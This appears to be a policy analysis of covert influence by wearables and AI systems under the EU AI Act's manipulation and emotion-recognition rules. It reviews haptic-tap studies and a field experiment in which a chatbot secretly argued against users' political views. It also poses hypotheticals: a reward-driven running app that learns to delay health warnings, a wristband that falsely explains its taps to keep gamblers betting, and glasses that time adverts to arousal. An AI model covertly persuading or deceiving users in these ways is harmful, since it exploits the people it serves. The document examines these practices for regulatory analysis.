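In a later trial, the comparison group also received some vibration, and the advantage disappeared. *Evaluating Doppel's impact on Anxiety and Focus amongst adults with ADHD* (Bartlett, Frings and colleagues, 2024) tested the wristband with 49 people aged 18 to 25, who used it in everyday life for eight weeks. Some could choose rhythms based on their resting heart rate, while others had an identical device that pulsed at most once a minute. The participants had a good idea of the purpose because the settings had names such as "relax" and "focus", but neither they nor the researchers knew who had which version.

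Average anxiety fell from 55.3 to 42.3 with the heartbeat rhythms and from 57.1 to 43.7 with the sparse pulses. Both groups improved by about 13 points, and the difference between them was not significant. Expectation or the passage of time could account for the improvement. Only 32 people completed the trial, too few to rule out a modest benefit from the heartbeat itself. Still, the result in daily life is disappointing for a technique that had seemed so effective in the laboratory.

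### A hidden treatment for craving

Zhao and colleagues come closer to behaviour that could harm someone. They recruited American adults whose drinking was hazardous but who were not in treatment. Their Apple Watch app tapped the wrist 30% more slowly than the wearer's current heart rate, within fixed limits:

taps per minute = 0.7 × heart rate, but never below 40 or above 65

At 90 heartbeats a minute, the watch tapped 63 times a minute. At 100, the formula gives 70, but the app would have capped it at 65. The limits kept the rhythm from feeling unnaturally slow, or so fast that it might arouse the wearer.

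Researchers supervised participants at home over a video call. The participants poured themselves a drink, imagined taking a sip and sniffed the drink repeatedly, but did not drink it. The researchers told the group with the watch that the taps helped the watch record heart signals and showed whether the sensors were working. They revealed the real purpose only afterwards, and explained that they had concealed it so that expectations would not affect the outcome.

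The taps reduced the rise in craving by a little over two points on a ten-point scale. They also kept heart rate variability steady, while it rose in the comparison group. Anxiety did not change in either group. After participants put the drink aside, craving returned to its earlier level with or without the taps.

These results come from only 26 people, 13 in each group, after the researchers excluded another eight for interruptions or poor data. For the first exposure to alcohol, the plausible reduction in craving ranged widely, from 0.1 to 4.2 points. Zhao and colleagues chose the sample size by assuming the effect would be as large as in earlier work, at 1.07 standard deviations. If the true effect were half a standard deviation, a study of this size would detect it only about one time in three, and the studies that did detect it would tend to overestimate it. The comparison group felt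 no taps, so distraction could explain some of the difference. The researchers measured craving but did not measure how much people drank.

Kim, Whitmore and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Emotional Effects of Enhanced Interoception via Heartbeat-Synchronized Haptic Feedback*, tested taps that matched the wearer's true heartbeat. Thirty people watched frightening and amusing film clips with real feedback, sham feedback or none. Before and after each clip, they rated how pleasant and how aroused they felt, and the researchers combined the two changes into a single measure of emotional disturbance:

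disturbance = √(change in pleasantness² + change in arousal²)

Someone whose pleasantness rating fell by 3 and whose arousal rose by 4 would score 5. Real feedback seemed to reduce disturbance during the frightening clips, especially in people who pay attention to their bodies. However, the team ran many comparisons, which made it more likely that at least one would look significant by chance. After Kim and colleagues corrected for this, none of the effects remained significant.

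It is still unclear why these effects occur. One theory is entrainment, in which the body synchronises with an outside rhythm, much as choir singers' heartbeats can synchronise with each other. But the doppel wearers felt calmer without a detectable change in heart rate. People may instead mistake the slow taps for their own pulse and conclude that they are calm. That would make the technique deceptive, because it would rely on a false belief about the wearer's own body. This explanation fits EmotionCheck better than doppel, whose wearers thought their blood pressure was being measured.

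In these studies, people could feel the taps but often did not know their purpose. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about stimuli too faint to notice, and more about influence that people misunderstand, which counts as subliminal only under the broad definition. Zhao and colleagues wrote the whole rule that controlled the taps, and the watch only followed it. Software of this kind is probably not an AI system under the AI Act, so the manipulation ban would not apply to it, however well the taps worked. The ban would apply if a trained model determined when the tapping started.

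### Prompts triggered by the body

The clearest example of a sensor-driven prompt changing what people do is the Anxiety Meter, a wearable that helps autistic children by openly alerting them to physical signs of anxiety, which some of them find hard to recognise. In the pilot randomised trial *Examining the effect of a wearable, anxiety detection technology*, children who used it were more likely to begin a calming strategy when researchers put them under stress in the laboratory. Their heart rates also rose less than those of the comparison group, but the trial found no significant effect on their breathing.

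Notifications may also increase stress if they offer no way to relieve it. The systematic review of wearables and AI lists this among the drawbacks of the study of teachers. A company that earns more from tense customers would have a reason to send such notifications.

To show that a prompt's timing matters, and not only that the prompt works, researchers need to compare prompts triggered by body signals with an equal number sent at random moments. They can use a micro-randomised trial, in which each prompt is randomised separately, so the same person sometimes receives one and sometimes does not. A well-known example is the trial of HeartSteps, an American walking app that tailored its suggestions to circumstances such as the time of day, the weather and the user's location, but not to stress.

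Watch scores are only weakly linked to feelings, which limits how much a seller could gain by using them to time offers. Suppose people accept 6% of offers when tense and 4% when calm, and are tense half the time. The table shows what a seller would gain from different ways of choosing when to make an offer.

| How the seller chooses the moment | Share of offers sent to tense people | Offers accepted |
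|---|---|---|
| At random | 50% | 5.0% |
| With a sensor that is right 60% of the time | 60% | 5.2% |
| With a perfect sensor | 100% | 6.0% |

The realistic sensor captures only a fifth of the possible gain. Software that learned directly from purchases might do better, since it could find patterns unrelated to feeling tense. But a company that wanted to claim this, or an authority that wanted to prove it, would have to test it first.

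None of these studies used a customer's physical state to time an advert or a sale. The nearest commercial evidence is the Facebook experiment in which make-up adverts led to more sales when they matched people's predicted personalities. Those adverts were matched to stable traits inferred from online behaviour rather than to a temporary state measured on the wrist.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

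The evidence for unconscious priming is weak, as critics of the famous 1996 study have argued, although people often assume that hidden influence is especially powerful. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran a field experiment on hidden influence by an AI system that people used in ordinary life. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, they built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota.

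For the first four weeks, everyone used an ordinary version of the chatbot and got to know it. The researchers then randomly assigned them to three groups for another eight weeks. One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each person's existing view on a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups kept the ordinary version. At the end, each person in one of these two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

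Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues calculated that in a ballot on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert persuasion would have shifted support by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 1-point shift is statistically indistinguishable from zero, with a plausible range of −1.6 to 3.7 points.

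One reason for the difference is that participants rarely encountered the covert message. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen it, even though the researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to every group's version. Even so, the chatbot never mentioned a basic income to 40% of the covert group.

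Velez and colleagues checked whether this alone explained the weak result. Being in the covert group raised the chance of hearing the assigned argument by 51 percentage points. If the instructions affected only the people who heard the argument, the average effect on them was

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

This effect is still only about a fifth as large as that of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats offered more openings for the subject heard the argument more than twice as often as those whose chats offered the fewest, but it was no more persuasive for them.

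The covert message was also much shorter. The sentences about a basic income came to 54 words in a typical conversation, compared with 212 from the chatbot in the open conversation. Timing may also have mattered, since the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, while many people in the covert group had last heard the argument days or weeks earlier. The covert effect was larger, at about 0.1, among people whose chats had included an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the survey. That comparison is only suggestive, because the researchers did not assign people to these groups at random.

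The experiment therefore does not show that secrecy itself weakens persuasion. It compared an occasional aside with a sustained argument, which differed in much more than openness. A smaller experiment by the same team helps separate these factors. During the first four weeks, the team paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had secret instructions to be either positive or balanced. The positive version shifted opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later. Hidden bias can therefore work reasonably well once people are discussing the subject, and its effect can last.

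Concealment was also incomplete, as people in the covert group were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would find it hard to make covert persuasion both effective and undetectable just by changing a chatbot's instructions. They add that participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information, which may have made them more wary. They also note that training a model to persuade could produce larger effects.

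### From a chatbot to a watch

The chatbot's main problem was that it had to wait for a conversation about money or work. A watch can vibrate or display a message at any time, and its wearer expects it to, so a company could use it to covertly influence every customer every day. But a watch's messages have to be short, and the experiment suggests that brief mentions persuade people much less than long conversations do. A watch with a voice assistant could also hold long conversations.

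Political opinions may also be a poor guide to purchases. Someone can buy a takeaway meal without changing their mind about anything, and a small push might be enough if they were already hungry. But a person can ignore an offer in a second, whereas the people in the open conversation were survey participants who had agreed to talk. Experiments on opinion cannot show whether these differences make purchases easier or harder to influence overall.

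Covert persuasion by a chatbot has to appear in its answers. Velez and colleagues therefore suggest that outside auditors could detect it by giving the chatbot the same prompts over time and checking whether its answers change. This would be harder with a watch that influenced people through timing alone, because every message could be accurate and harmless on its own. An auditor would also need to know what the sensors had recorded when each message was sent.

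### Which experiments are still missing

Outside the laboratory, researchers have shown that a watch can track sleep to some extent, that its stress score may have little to do with how people feel, and that an AI system can covertly shift opinions by a very small amount. They have also shown that taps with a hidden purpose can calm people or reduce a craving, but only in short, controlled experiments. They have not used a person's physical state to time a covert influence and then measured whether the person made a harmful decision. Evidence that these devices can calm people also doesn't prove that they could make people anxious, or that anxious people would then spend more.

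A suitable experiment would randomly assign some wearers to receive offers when their pulse suggested they were tense, and others to receive them at random moments. Half of each group, also chosen at random, would learn how the system chose the moment, to test whether concealing this affected their response.

Effects this small are hard to test because a trial would need so many people. In the example above, a perfect sensor raised acceptance from 5% to 6%. A trial that sent each person one offer would need about 8,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase. It would need about 190,000 in each group to detect the realistic sensor's increase, from 5% to 5.2%. Repeated offers to the same people would reduce these numbers. The trials of tapping devices had only between 26 and 72 participants, whereas a company with millions of customers could run the experiment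 in an afternoon.

The AI Act would treat a university and a company differently here. It exempts systems used solely for scientific research, so a European university could build a chatbot like the one used by Velez and colleagues, or a watch app with a learning model, and test covert influence on volunteers without breaching the manipulation ban. Data protection law and the usual ethical review would still apply. In the study of drinkers, for example, the university's review board approved the deception, and the researchers told participants the study's true purpose immediately afterwards.

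A manufacturer that tried the same technique on its existing customers could not rely on that exemption. If it tested the technique only on sales of cheap snacks, it would probably avoid significant harm and so stay outside the ban. But it would then know whether the technique worked before using it to sell anything more dangerous.

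## Which rules apply when a wearable infers emotions?

If a watch infers that its wearer is tense but is not used to sell her anything, the manipulation ban would not apply. Other parts of the AI Act regulate the inference itself, whether or not it changes a decision or harms anyone. They ban it at work and in education, treat it as high-risk elsewhere, and require organisations that use it to tell the people concerned.

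These rules concern emotion recognition systems, which Article 3(39) defines as AI systems for "identifying or inferring emotions or intentions" of people from their biometric data. A manufacturer could therefore avoid the rules if its readings were not biometric data, or if its software inferred something other than an emotion or intention.

### Is a pulse reading biometric data?

EU law has two definitions of biometric data. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, biometric data result from specific technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and must "allow or confirm the unique identification" of that person. The data a phone extracts from a fingerprint to unlock meet this test, but an average heart rate of 72 beats per minute does not, because millions of people share it. Article 3(34) of the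 AI Act uses almost the same words but omits the condition about identification. The European Commission applies each definition within its own field, so the same reading can be biometric data under the AI Act but not under the GDPR.

*Red Lines under EU AI Act*, the Future of Privacy Forum's analysis of the ban on emotion recognition, describes a 2022 case in which Hungary's data protection authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in recorded voices. The authority treated the voice data as ordinary personal data and did not expressly classify them as biometric under the GDPR. But under the AI Act, the same analysis would count as emotion recognition from biometric data.

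The Future of Privacy Forum questions whether the Commission can separate the definitions so sharply, because recital 14 of the AI Act says that its concept of biometric data should be interpreted "in the light of" the GDPR's. If that restored the GDPR's condition about identification, many emotion recognition systems would fall outside the rules, since software can label someone angry without knowing who she is. The Commission has the better argument, because the legislators knew the GDPR's wording and left the condition out, and recital 14 itself mentions recognising emotions as a use of biometric data. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) cite that recital to support the broad reading.

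Paragraph 251 of the Commission's prohibition guidelines lists heartbeats, EEG and electrocardiograms (ECG, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) among the sources of biometric data. It classes them, rather oddly, as behavioural biometrics, alongside gait and typing rhythm. Skin conductance is not on the list, but it reflects sweating, which is plainly physiological.

It is less obvious that a raw pulse reading meets every part of the definition. The reading is personal data if the wearer is identifiable, as she is when she has an account. Although "characteristics" suggests something lasting, the fact that a heart rate is temporary does not by itself exclude it, because a frown is also temporary and the Act clearly treats facial expressions as a basis for emotion recognition.

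The words "specific technical processing" are harder to apply. A manufacturer could argue that the raw light measurements from a watch's optical sensor are not yet biometric data, just as an ordinary photograph becomes biometric data under the GDPR only when someone processes it by special technical means. But this argument would rarely help. Synheart Emotion, for example, bases its label on figures that it computes from the filtered signal. The maker of a neural network that worked directly from the light signal would have a slightly better case, but the European Commission describes biometric systems as turning measurable bodily characteristics into machine-readable data, which is what the sensor does. The Commission's draft also gives heart rate as an example of biometric data.

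The source of an inference can therefore matter more than its content. An AI coach on a watch uses biometric data if it infers sadness from the wearer's typing rhythm or tone of voice, but not if it infers it from the words she types.

### Emotions and physical states

Recital 18 lists emotions such as happiness, anger, shame, excitement and amusement, and the European Commission wants authorities to interpret the concept widely. A company cannot avoid the rules by saying that its software detects an "angry attitude". However, the recital excludes physical states "such as pain or fatigue", and the Commission says that detecting sickness is not emotion recognition either.

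The Future of Privacy Forum warns that the line between emotions and physical states is thin, because pain and fatigue can produce expressions that look like emotions. It also found nothing in the prohibition guidelines that settles whether a mood is an emotion. The Commission has since answered that question by citing a mood-monitoring watch as an example of emotion recognition. Recital 18 mentions none of the scores that wearables commonly display, and each could be classed as an emotion or a physical state.

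| Score | Case for an emotion | Case for a physical state |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | The Commission treats stress monitoring at work as something the ban covers | The score may reflect only bodily strain, which exercise or illness can also cause |
| Readiness | Weak, unless the score includes mood or motivation | It usually combines sleep, activity and heart rate variability, so it is close to fatigue |
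| Focus | The Commission counts boredom as an emotion and says that schools may not infer students' "interest and attention" | A driver can lose focus through drowsiness, which the Commission treats as physical |
| Arousal | The Commission mentions "emotional arousal" together with anxiousness | Climbing stairs also arouses the body |

Stress is the most important of these because so many watches are advertised as measuring it. One of the Commission's examples is a device that measures anxiety "based on measured stress levels". The example treats anxiety as the emotion and stress as evidence for it, so a stress score alone might be only a bodily measurement. But the Commission also says that the ban's medical and safety exceptions do not permit general stress monitoring at work. That statement would be unnecessary if stress monitoring fell outside the ban altogether.

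The AI Act's definition of an emotion recognition system depends on what the system is for, so one that detects emotions poorly still qualifies. A manufacturer would therefore not gain much by pointing out that Garmin's stress score barely tracked how stressed students said they felt. If a company advertises a score as a way to see when you feel tense, it has given the system the purpose of detecting emotions. To deny that purpose, it would have to tell customers that the score is a poor guide to their feelings.

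If "stress" attracts regulation, a manufacturer could also rename the score "strain" without changing the software. An authority would learn more from what the model was trained to predict than from the label. A model trained on people's reports of feeling tense infers a feeling, whatever the score is called, while one trained on lost sleep or slower reactions estimates fatigue. The Commission does not propose this test, but the test would fit its warning about "attitudes".

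The definition also covers intentions, a term the Act does not explain. Software that predicts purchases from a wearer's pulse might count as inferring an intention to buy, even if it does not label an emotion first. The manufacturer could reply that predicting what a wearer will do is different from inferring what she intends. She may not be thinking about dinner when the software predicts that she will accept a dinner offer.

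### The ban at work and in education

Article 5(1)(f) has banned AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions since February 2025. It doesn't use the term "emotion recognition system", but the European Commission applies that term's definition, which limits the ban to inferences from biometric data. The Commission also seems to read the ban as covering intentions. The Dutch data protection authority agrees, while the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the article mentions only emotions. If the ban covers only emotions, an employer might be free to use facial analysis in video calls to predict who plans to resign.

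According to Recital 44, the ban exists because emotion recognition is unreliable and because employees and students are in a weaker position than the institutions that would use it. Only the second reason explains why the ban covers just workplaces and education, since software can misread customers just as badly. For example, a call centre may use voice analysis to detect anger in its callers, but not in its staff.

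The Commission interprets "workplace" and "education" broadly. A workplace may be a car, an outdoor site or a virtual space, and the ban protects contractors, trainees, volunteers and job applicants as well as employees. Education includes public and private institutions at every level. A student may choose to learn a language with an app that infers her emotions, but the ban prohibits her college from requiring her to use it.

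The ban has an exception for medical and safety reasons, which the Commission reads narrowly. Therapeutic use means using medical devices with a CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU rules. The Commission accepts emotion recognition that assists autistic students, so a school might be able to use something like the Anxiety Meter if it were a certified medical device. Safety means protecting life and health, so an employer cannot use the exception to prevent theft or fraud. Even a permitted use must be strictly necessary and limited in duration, scale and the people it covers. The Commission suggests that employers get a written expert opinion first and consider whether a less intrusive method would work.

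Most workplace wellbeing programmes would fail this test. The Commission rejects general monitoring of stress levels and says that systems that detect burnout or depression at work remain prohibited. An employer could object that depression is a medical condition and that the article exempts systems used for "medical or safety reasons" without further qualification. A court might well agree if a doctor used a certified device to diagnose depression in individual employees. The Commission's position is stronger for routine screening of a whole workforce, because almost any employer could describe its interest in staff emotions as concern for their health. The Commission also notes that continuous monitoring with wearables may itself increase stress at work.

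Member states may protect workers further. For example, they can prohibit emotion recognition at work even for medical purposes.

Article 5(1)(g) is a separate ban that applies in every setting. It prohibits AI systems that use biometric data to sort individuals by race, sexual orientation or sex life, political views, religious or philosophical convictions, or trade union membership. A headset that inferred someone's sexual orientation from how their pupils reacted to pictures would break this ban. Health and emotions are not on the list, so the ban does not cover a watch that only classifies its wearer as anxious.

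### High-risk everywhere else

The EU's data protection bodies wanted the ban to extend well beyond work and education. In a joint opinion quoted by the Future of Privacy Forum, they called the use of AI to infer emotions "highly undesirable" and asked the legislators to prohibit it, with exceptions for purposes such as health and research. The legislators instead listed emotion recognition in other settings as a high-risk use in Annex III. Systems exempt from the workplace ban for medical or safety reasons are generally high-risk too.

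In section 3.1.4 of its draft guidelines on high-risk classification, published on 19 May 2026, the European Commission gives the example of a "smart watch mood monitor". The watch uses signals such as voice and heart rate to infer whether users are sad, curious, happy or bored, helps them recognise their emotional state and suggests ways to improve it. The Commission classes it as high-risk regardless of whether anyone but the user sees the results. The only reason it gives in the example is that inferring emotions "is intrusive".

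That reason is weak for a device that someone buys to learn about her moods. Better reasons are that a false label can affect how she feels and what she does, and that a software update could later put a private reading to commercial use. But these concerns apply almost equally to a readiness score that the same watch computes from the same pulse, which probably falls outside the category. The draft therefore gives manufacturers a reason to sell scores about the body and avoid words for feelings. *Brussels Orders Algorithms*, from the news site heise online, predicted that the smartwatch example would cause discussion in the wearable industry.

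Manufacturers have few ways to avoid the high-risk classification if their product infers emotions. Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, meaning those that automatically process personal data to evaluate aspects of a person such as health, interests or behaviour. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, according to the draft. But a mood label is a judgement about an individual, so the exemption seems unavailable to nearly every wearable that produces one.

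A company that puts pulse analysis in the watch and the mood label in a phone app also cannot assess each part alone, because the draft treats AI components with a combined high-risk purpose as one system. If an independent developer builds a mood app that uses the watch's ordinary pulse data, the app is an emotion recognition system, but the watch is not unless its maker also intended it for that purpose. Emotion recognition does not have to be a product's main function, since the Commission asks only whether the intended purpose includes a listed use.

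From December 2027, providers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, document how their systems work, enable automatic logging and state the systems' accuracy in the instructions for use. Stating accuracy could be awkward for a company whose mood or stress labels barely match what wearers report. The logs might also help an authority establish what a device had detected before it sent an offer.

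The example may still change before then. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by a compliance company, reports that the Commission extended its consultation by a month, to 23 July 2026, and promised to adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year.

### The duty to inform

Article 50(3) requires deployers to tell people that an emotion recognition system is operating on them. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The law allows a later start only for marking AI-generated content, not for emotion recognition. The duty covers analysis of recorded data as well as live analysis.

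The Commission also issued guidelines on these duties in July 2026. According to law firm Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*, they give "a wearable that infers mood" as an example and require a visible or audible notice no later than a person's first exposure. A pop-up before a game starts would be enough. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) postponed the guidelines' formal adoption until all the translations were available, but this did not delay the duty itself.

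The notice required by Article 50(3) can be very short, and the European Commission says it does not have to explain the system's purpose. A company could comply by writing "This device uses emotion recognition", even if it used the results to decide when to show adverts. The wearer would not learn from this notice that the adverts were timed to her emotional state, which is the fact she would most need in order to resist their influence. The GDPR imposes separate duties to inform people, and a company can often combine the two notices.

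With a consumer wearable, it is not always clear who must give the notice. A wearer who uses the device privately is not a deployer, and the manufacturer does not have this duty merely because it is the provider. If the watch does all the analysis itself and only the wearer uses the results, there may be no deployer. If the manufacturer analyses her emotions on its own servers and uses the results to select adverts, it is probably using the system under its own authority and must inform her. A clinic that gives the watch to its patients is more clearly a deployer.

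A wearable may also infer the emotions of people other than its wearer. If a shop's staff wear glasses that infer customers' emotions, the shop must tell the customers, but the AI Act doesn't require a man who wears the same glasses on a date to tell the other person.

### One wristband, two settings

Suppose a wristband measures pulse and skin conductance, and a trained model uses these readings to label the wearer "calm", "tense" or "bored". When the label is "tense", the wristband suggests a breathing exercise.

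Suppose a nurse buys a wristband that infers emotions and wears it all day, including at the hospital. She uses it privately and the hospital does not use it at all, so the imbalance of power behind the ban on inferring emotions in the workplace is missing, even though the ban's literal wording might seem to cover her use. If the European Commission keeps its smartwatch example, the manufacturer must comply with the high-risk rules once they apply. The manufacturer must also comply with the manipulation ban, which the Commission expressly says can apply to emotion recognition outside work and education.

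But if the nurse's manager asks to see her readings, or offers a bonus to staff who share them, the hospital is arguably using the system to infer its employees' emotions, even though it did not buy the wristbands.

Now suppose the hospital issues the wristband to every nurse to reduce stress. This is the general stress monitoring that the Commission rejects. The hospital's good intentions do not make it lawful, and neither does the nurses' consent, because Article 5(1)(f) has no exception for consent. The manufacturer also breaks the ban if it markets the wristband to employers for this purpose.

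The Commission leaves some crowd monitoring outside the ban, such as analysing the general noise and mood in a place, provided that the system does not infer any individual's emotions. A wristband cannot meet that condition, even if the hospital looks only at the average for each ward, because it has to label each nurse's emotions before anyone can calculate an average.

The case is harder if only the nurse can see her label. The Commission allows employers to use emotion recognition for personal training if the results do not reach human resources staff and cannot affect the working relationship. The article has no exception for training, so the Commission seems to have reasoned that the danger lies in what an employer could do with the results. The hospital could argue that the same reasoning covers a private stress label. But the Commission does not extend the exception beyond training,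 and it rejects general stress monitoring without addressing who sees the readings, so a cautious employer would not rely on this argument.

A chemical plant could issue the wristband to technicians who handle dangerous substances, if high stress during that work would create a specific danger. It could use the readings to warn the technicians while they work, but not to assess their performance, and it could not extend the scheme to the accounts department. It would also have to tell the technicians about the system.

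The hospital could replace the software with a version that estimates only fatigue. Article 5(1)(f) would no longer apply, because fatigue is a physical state. The sensors would be the same, though, and managers could still learn which nurses had slept badly. If they used the scores to monitor performance or allocate shifts, the system could still be high-risk under a different heading of Annex III, the one that covers the management of workers.

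## How would the ban apply to particular devices?

The hospital's wristband is hypothetical, but many consumer products now measure the body and advise the wearer on what to do. Their manufacturers' announcements show how far these products already go beyond measuring the body to trying to influence the wearer.

### What devices sold in 2026 can do

Watches, bands and rings now give advice as well as readings. Apple (2026) announced in September that its Watch Series 12 and Ultra 4 measure heart rate every five seconds, and heart rate variability as often as every five minutes. Apple was the only brand in Jamieson and colleagues' comparison that did not turn heart rate variability into a score, but the new watches now combine recent activity, vital signs and sleep into a readiness score from 0 to 10. They also give one of four recommendations: "Recover", "Pace Yourself", "Ready" or "Go For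 It". Wearers can see which factors affect their score. Another feature, Workout Buddy, uses fitness data to give motivational comments through headphones.

Google launched its Health Coach worldwide in May 2026. The coach runs on Google's Gemini models and sends "timely insights and nudges". Each day it suggests what to focus on, based on the wearer's readiness, their progress and the weather. Google has committed not to use Fitbit users' health and wellness data for Google Ads, but that commitment covers one use of the data, and the manipulation ban applies with or without it.

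The AI in WHOOP's fitness band starts conversations by push notification, for example to ask whether stress at work is improving. Each morning it advises wearers "when to push, when to rest", and they can view and edit what it remembers about them. According to WHOOP's app listing, the app also scores stress in real time from 0 to 3, and wearers can then choose a breathing session to become more alert or more relaxed. WHOOP says its guidance improves over time but does not say whether the software learns which messages people act on.

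Smart rings offer similar features. Oura's *what is cumulative stress* describes a measure of long-term stress based on 31 days of data, and The Shortcut's *Oura Ring 5 is 40% smaller* reports that the latest ring relies on an adviser built on a large language model. Oura's Health Radar continuously scans heart and breathing signals and alerts the wearer only to patterns that seem to matter. Oura's *new software features* announced Health Radar for the US, the United Arab Emirates and India, but not for Europe. By contrast, *Track subtle changes in your body with Health Guardian features* (Thng, 2026) describes a Pixel Watch function available only in certain European countries. It detects a dangerous fall in blood oxygen and can call the emergency services if the wearer does not respond.

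Meta sells its Ray-Ban Display smart glasses with a wristband that measures electrical activity in the muscles. Jaloza (2026), in *CES 2026*, explains that wearers can scroll and select with small finger movements, or write a message with a finger on any surface. The wristband is sensitive enough to detect muscle activity in people who cannot move their hands. Jaloza presents these signals as a way to control devices, not to infer the wearer's mood. Meta postponed the glasses' European launch in January, but Henderson (2026), in *Meta Ray-Ban Display finally coming to the UK and Europe*, reported in September that they would arrive in October. They were due to reach five new markets in the autumn, according to Washenko (2026), in *Meta Ray-Ban Display getting feature updates including holographic avatar support*.

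Several companies now build EEG into ordinary-looking products. The start-up Neurable and the audio brand Master & Dynamic sell headphones that alert wearers when their attention wanes and advise them to rest (*The CES Companies Hoping Your Brain Is the Next Big Thing*, 2026). Neurable has also worked with the gaming brand HyperX on a headset that supposedly improves focus and reaction time, and its platform includes a mind-controlled game (Fitt Insider, *Neurable Raises $35M to Scale Noninvasive Brain Tech*, 2025). CES 2026 also featured brain-sensing earbuds and sleep headbands that alter brainwaves, according to neurotechdigest's *Consumer Neurotech at CES 2026* (2026).

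Neurable licenses its technology to companies that want to add it to their own headphones, hats, glasses or headbands. The company whose brand is on a device may therefore not have developed the software that interprets the signals. According to the *neurotech market atlas*, a survey by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, 38% of consumer neurotechnology firms are based in Europe.

None of these descriptions mentions a sales offer timed to the wearer's physical state, or a stimulus whose purpose the company conceals. None of the five cases below describes a product named above. Four are invented, and the other comes from the European Commission. In each case, a company sells the device in the EU, so condition 1 depends only on whether the software is an AI system.

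### A coach that keeps people running

A running app on a smartwatch learns by trial and error, with minutes of exercise as its reward. Over several months, it learns that people with a raised resting pulse and low heart rate variability tend to skip their run if it advises them to rest, but are more likely to go if it mentions their unbroken streak or a friend who has already run. Without anyone at the company planning it, the app starts sending the encouraging message in the morning and delaying the advice to rest until the evening. One morning, it encourages a man with a fever, who runs 15 kilometres and collapses with a serious heart problem.

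The app meets condition 1 because it has learned from its users' behaviour when to send each message. It probably meets condition 2 too, because the encouragement exploits users' wish to keep a streak going when they should stop, and the delayed warning misleads them about their health. The European Commission recognises that manipulative and deceptive techniques can reinforce each other in this way.

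The Commission distinguishes a system's objective from the purpose stated in its instructions or advertising, and accepts that a system can pursue an implicit objective. An app that repeatedly delays the one message that reduces its reward seems to be doing this. That would weaken any argument by the company that the manipulation was incidental because it had set the software only the goal of increasing exercise.

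Condition 3 is harder to prove for this man because he knew he felt ill. However, he did not know how far his readings had moved from their normal range, and he had come to rely on the app to tell him. A randomised comparison would give better evidence about users in general. If 70% of people rested after an immediate warning but only 40% after a delayed one, the delay would have changed the decisions of at least 30 in every 100 people.

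Under condition 4, the total harm may be significant even if the risk to each person is small. Suppose that the delayed warnings cause 200,000 users to go on 2 million extra runs a year, and that one in 50,000 of those runs ends in a medical emergency. Each user's annual risk is about 1 in 5,000, but the app causes about 40 emergencies a year. By the reasoning in the Commission's wellbeing chatbot example, those 40 emergencies matter more than the low individual risk.

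The ban would therefore probably apply. The company's best argument is that a hard but harmless week of training can change someone's readings the same way an illness does, so the app did not hide a clear sign of danger. This argument would be more convincing if the app did not use the same readings to advise people to rest.

The result would change if the app always showed the warning immediately and stopped encouraging people to run until their readings recovered. This seems feasible, since Apple and WHOOP already advertise that their products advise people to rest.

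### A calming pulse for gamblers

A wristband manufacturer has a contract with a betting app. The wristband measures pulse and skin conductance, and a trained model uses these readings to predict when a man is about to stop betting, which he usually does when his losses make him tense. The wristband then starts tapping his wrist more slowly than his heart is beating. He becomes calmer and continues to bet. The settings page describes the taps as "sensor calibration". A share-trading app could use the same wristband to keep someone trading.

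This is an AI system because it uses a trained model, unlike the fixed formula that Zhao and colleagues used with drinkers. Condition 2 is easy to prove because the taps are subliminal even on the narrow definition if the man does not feel them, and the false explanation is deceptive if he does.

Condition 3 is the main difficulty, because calm people often make better decisions. The company could argue that a relaxed gambler is more likely to notice that he is losing and go home. An authority could reply that the company suppressed a useful warning, his tension, just as he was about to act on it. Both arguments are plausible, and the experiments with tapping devices do not show which is right. If slow taps reduced the urge to gamble, as they reduced drinkers' cravings in Zhao and colleagues' study, the wristband might make people stop sooner.

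If the manufacturer earned money under the contract for every extra minute of betting, the contract could give an authority strong evidence that the manufacturer meant to distort people's behaviour. It would not show that the taps worked, but the companies' own records might, especially if the companies had withheld the taps from some customers at random.

Condition 4 depends on how much people lose. If the taps lead the man to place 20 extra bets of €50 in an evening, and the betting company keeps 5% of all stakes on average, he can expect to lose an extra €50. Three such evenings a week would cost him €7,800 a year. That would probably be significant harm for most people, and gambling could also damage their mental health.

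The ban would probably apply if the records showed that the taps kept people betting for longer. Without such evidence, the case would be weak, even though the deception is obvious. The ban would probably not apply if a randomised test found that people stopped betting at the same time with or without the taps, because the taps would then have caused neither a different decision nor any losses.

The vulnerability ban might also apply if the model targeted people deeply in debt, but an authority would still need evidence that the taps had distorted their behaviour.

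### Offers timed to arousal

A pair of smart glasses measures a woman's pupils and the pulse at the bridge of her nose. A trained model estimates her arousal from these readings, and when the estimate is high, the display shows her an offer for a meal or clothes. The items cost €30 on average, and the price does not depend on her readings. She recognises the offers as adverts and has accepted a notice saying that the company uses her data to "personalise" its service, but she does not know that her readings determine when the offers appear.

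The trained model meets condition 1. The company that sells the glasses under its own name would be the provider of the finished system even if it had licensed the model from another firm.

Condition 2 is probably met because the glasses secretly read her state to time their offers, like the advertising system in the Commission's example, even though they do not charge her higher prices.

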